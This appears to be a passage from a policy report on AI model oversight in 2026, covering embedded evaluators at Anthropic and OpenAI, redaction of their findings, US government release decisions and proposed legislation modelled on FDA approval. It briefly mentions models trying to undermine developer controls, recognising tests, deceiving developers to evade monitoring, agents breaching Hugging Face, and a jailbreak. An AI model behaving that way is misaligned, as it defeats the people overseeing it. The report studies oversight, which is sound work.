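Developers also choose many of the thresholds their models must stay below. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company may sometimes have good reason to relax a threshold, but warns that it will tend to find reasons when a release is pending. The FDA had a similar worry about how Karyopharm chose its methods for the selinexor comparison.

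### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that month.

Evaluators previously received most models in final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can cause harm while only the developer is using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The agents that breached Hugging Face did so during development, so testing the finished product could not have prevented the breach.

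A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people. If AI regulation copied only the FDA's final review, it would cover the release of models but not the earlier period in which several of the 2026 incidents happened.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

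On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The details in the table come from the organisations' announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
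| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards high-scoring behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

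Apollo has the most ambitious assignment. It will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Testing that claim requires field data, and finding no attempts is weak evidence unless the monitoring would have caught one. Apollo will also examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable, so its two reports may show how much weight to give a lack of recorded attempts.

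The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce can report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal messages. Employees can point evaluators to problems the evaluators would not have thought to look for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with staff on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. OpenAI replied that evaluators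 can ask to speak to more people, that such arrangements do not yet have standards, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

### Who can redact or delay the findings

Until recently, OpenAI had close to a veto over outside evaluators' findings. Contract extracts it published in November 2025 show that evaluators needed its written approval before publishing, and that results from unreleased models were classed as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never made payment depend on the result.

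The new agreements leave the evaluators more freedom. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

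Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which nobody else can test. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that would affect whether people should use a model already on sale.

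*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but the company can redact much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

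Secrecy towards the public does not by itself make this review weaker than the FDA's, since the FDA also keeps commercial secrets and publishes little about new uses of approved drugs. But FDA reviewers can see all the data, and the agency can refuse an application. METR's staff inside Anthropic can see a great deal, but they have no power to block a release.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR also lacks the independence and staff for the role, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of METR's people. This is a fair objection to calling METR a regulator but a weaker reason to disregard its findings,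 since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and disclosed the redactions.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The FDA was able to repeat Astellas's analysis of tacrolimus, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis from which the company has removed the main evidence.

### How the US government judged releases in 2026

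American developers can voluntarily submit models for testing before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the policy group Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic assessments.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In the meantime, officials intervened in two releases.

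| Date | Decision | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended public access | Another company's report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| Later | Removal of the controls | No explanation |
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities |
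| 8 July | Clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | None that the administration has explained |

The Fable 5 decision followed the discovery of a *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Sexton writes that the company that found it alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton also cites a Wall Street Journal report that traces the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and the government.

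A single jailbreak can prove that someone can get round a model's safeguards, but not that the model is more dangerous than its rivals, which may have similar unreported weaknesses. To establish that, officials would have had to try the same attacks on other models and measure how much harmful help each one gave. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received very different treatment. However, the evidence cited for the similarity is a comparison of the two models' coding ability, so Fable 5 may still have posed a greater risk.

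OpenAI gave the GPT-5.6 preview to a small group of trusted partners and shared their names with the government. The reported clearance came twelve days after the preview. If officials used records from those days, they could have found common faults, such as the flattery that users noticed in GPT-4o within two days. The records would have been almost useless for judging deliberate misuse, because OpenAI had chosen the users for being trustworthy. A drug company would have a similar problem if it tested whether a drug was addictive only on people with no history of addiction.

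The incident records were also incomplete. OpenAI discovered the cryptocurrency wallet incident, which involved a GPT-5.6 model, two months after the clearance.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree when the government asked it to limit a release. The institute accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that the administration decides in secret, with no public standard, and could favour companies it likes. Outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was politically motivated unless the reasons are published.

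### No existing standard to relax

In section 3022 of the Cures Act, Congress let real-world evidence help meet an existing standard. A drug company that submits no convincing evidence cannot sell its drug for a new use. Federal law has no corresponding standard for frontier models, so a developer can normally release one without convincing evidence.

This makes the Cures Act an odd template for AI legislation. If Congress copied section 3022 and replaced "drug" with "AI model", field data could "help to support" an approval, but no developer needs approval to release a model. The Act's flexibility is useful because the FDA refuses approval by default, which gives companies a reason to collect evidence and show it to the agency.

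Three proposals in Congress would change AI developers' legal position, though none was law in early December. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to defining what a developer would have to show. It calls for enough protection that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This closely resembles the rule *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* from the start of this report. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model would contribute to it in one of several listed ways.

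The definition describes how much risk is acceptable, but not what evidence would prove that a model meets it. For drugs, the law specifies adequate and well-controlled investigations. Under the FRONTIER Act, private *independent verification organisations* would propose measures and methods, and an official in the Commerce Department would license the organisations with adequate plans. The department would later set minimum requirements for their assessments. Field data could count if a verifier proposed using them and the official agreed.

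They could do little to prove that a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a model might cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and its benefits are worth 100 lives a year. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1%. By the rule of three, showing this from the record alone would take about 300 years without a disaster, at the same level of use. If the developer forecasts benefits worth 1,000 lives a year instead, the limit rises to 10% and the record needed falls to 30 years. A more optimistic forecast of benefits would therefore lower the safety standard the model has to meet.

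Randomised trials are better suited to testing part of the definition. Help with a biological weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", so a verifier has to work out what the model adds to a search engine. The trial with biology novices made that comparison, which is impossible with usage logs.

Field data would be more useful for the bill's *critical safety incidents*. These include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The last category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so it depends on how models behave in ordinary use. These incidents should be more common than catastrophes, and each would reveal a weakness before it led to something worse.

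The bill would also let the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This would give verifiers a reason to be careful, but disasters are too rare to expose careless verifiers. If a verifier wrongly passed ten models, each with a 1% yearly chance of disaster, there would be about a 90% chance of no disaster in the first year.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the other two proposals, as well as a revised FRONTIER Act that sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make refusal the default, as it is for drugs. When a developer first applied, there would be no public record of the model's use, so a regulator would have to rely on designed tests, the developer's internal use and records of earlier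 models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, they could have a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw.

### Arguments over an FDA for AI

Sexton wants mandatory vetting of frontier models before release because the United States already vets medicines, cars and nuclear technology. CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting, but either option would require CAISI to have a budget of at least $100 million a year. Sexton also wants evaluation to continue after release, because a finding that a model is safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". In the memo, Sexton criticises the July version of the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release.

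Critics of approval systems worry about delay, and Sexton concedes much of the point. The FDA can take years to act. In June 2026 it approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had been using for years. New frontier models appear every few months. Giving the decision to the executive branch also invites political interference. Private auditors might be faster and better protected from the White House, but the developers would pay them, so they could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

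Under the earlier rule, waiting is better when (1 − *p*)*H* is larger than *dpB*. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and will be useful for eight months before something better replaces it. A reliable two-month review uses up a quarter of that time, so it is worthwhile if the harm from an unsafe model is more than 2.25 times the benefit from a safe one. If the review takes all eight months, the harm has to be more than nine times the benefit. A slow review of every fault in a chatbot would probably lose more in benefits than it prevented in harm, but even a slow review could be justified for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

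Supporters of staged release argue that developers learn how to make AI safe mainly by letting people use it, starting with a small group. Waymo's gradual expansion supports this argument, but Waymo first tested its cars in other ways, and both the company and California could quickly restrict the cars. A developer can't restrict a model that way after publishing its weights.

Early access can also protect people directly. Sexton proposes giving a new model first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had it. If more organisations qualified than the developer could supply, the developer could choose among them by lottery and compare those that received the model with those still waiting. The comparison would show how much the model helped defenders, but not what attackers would do with it later.
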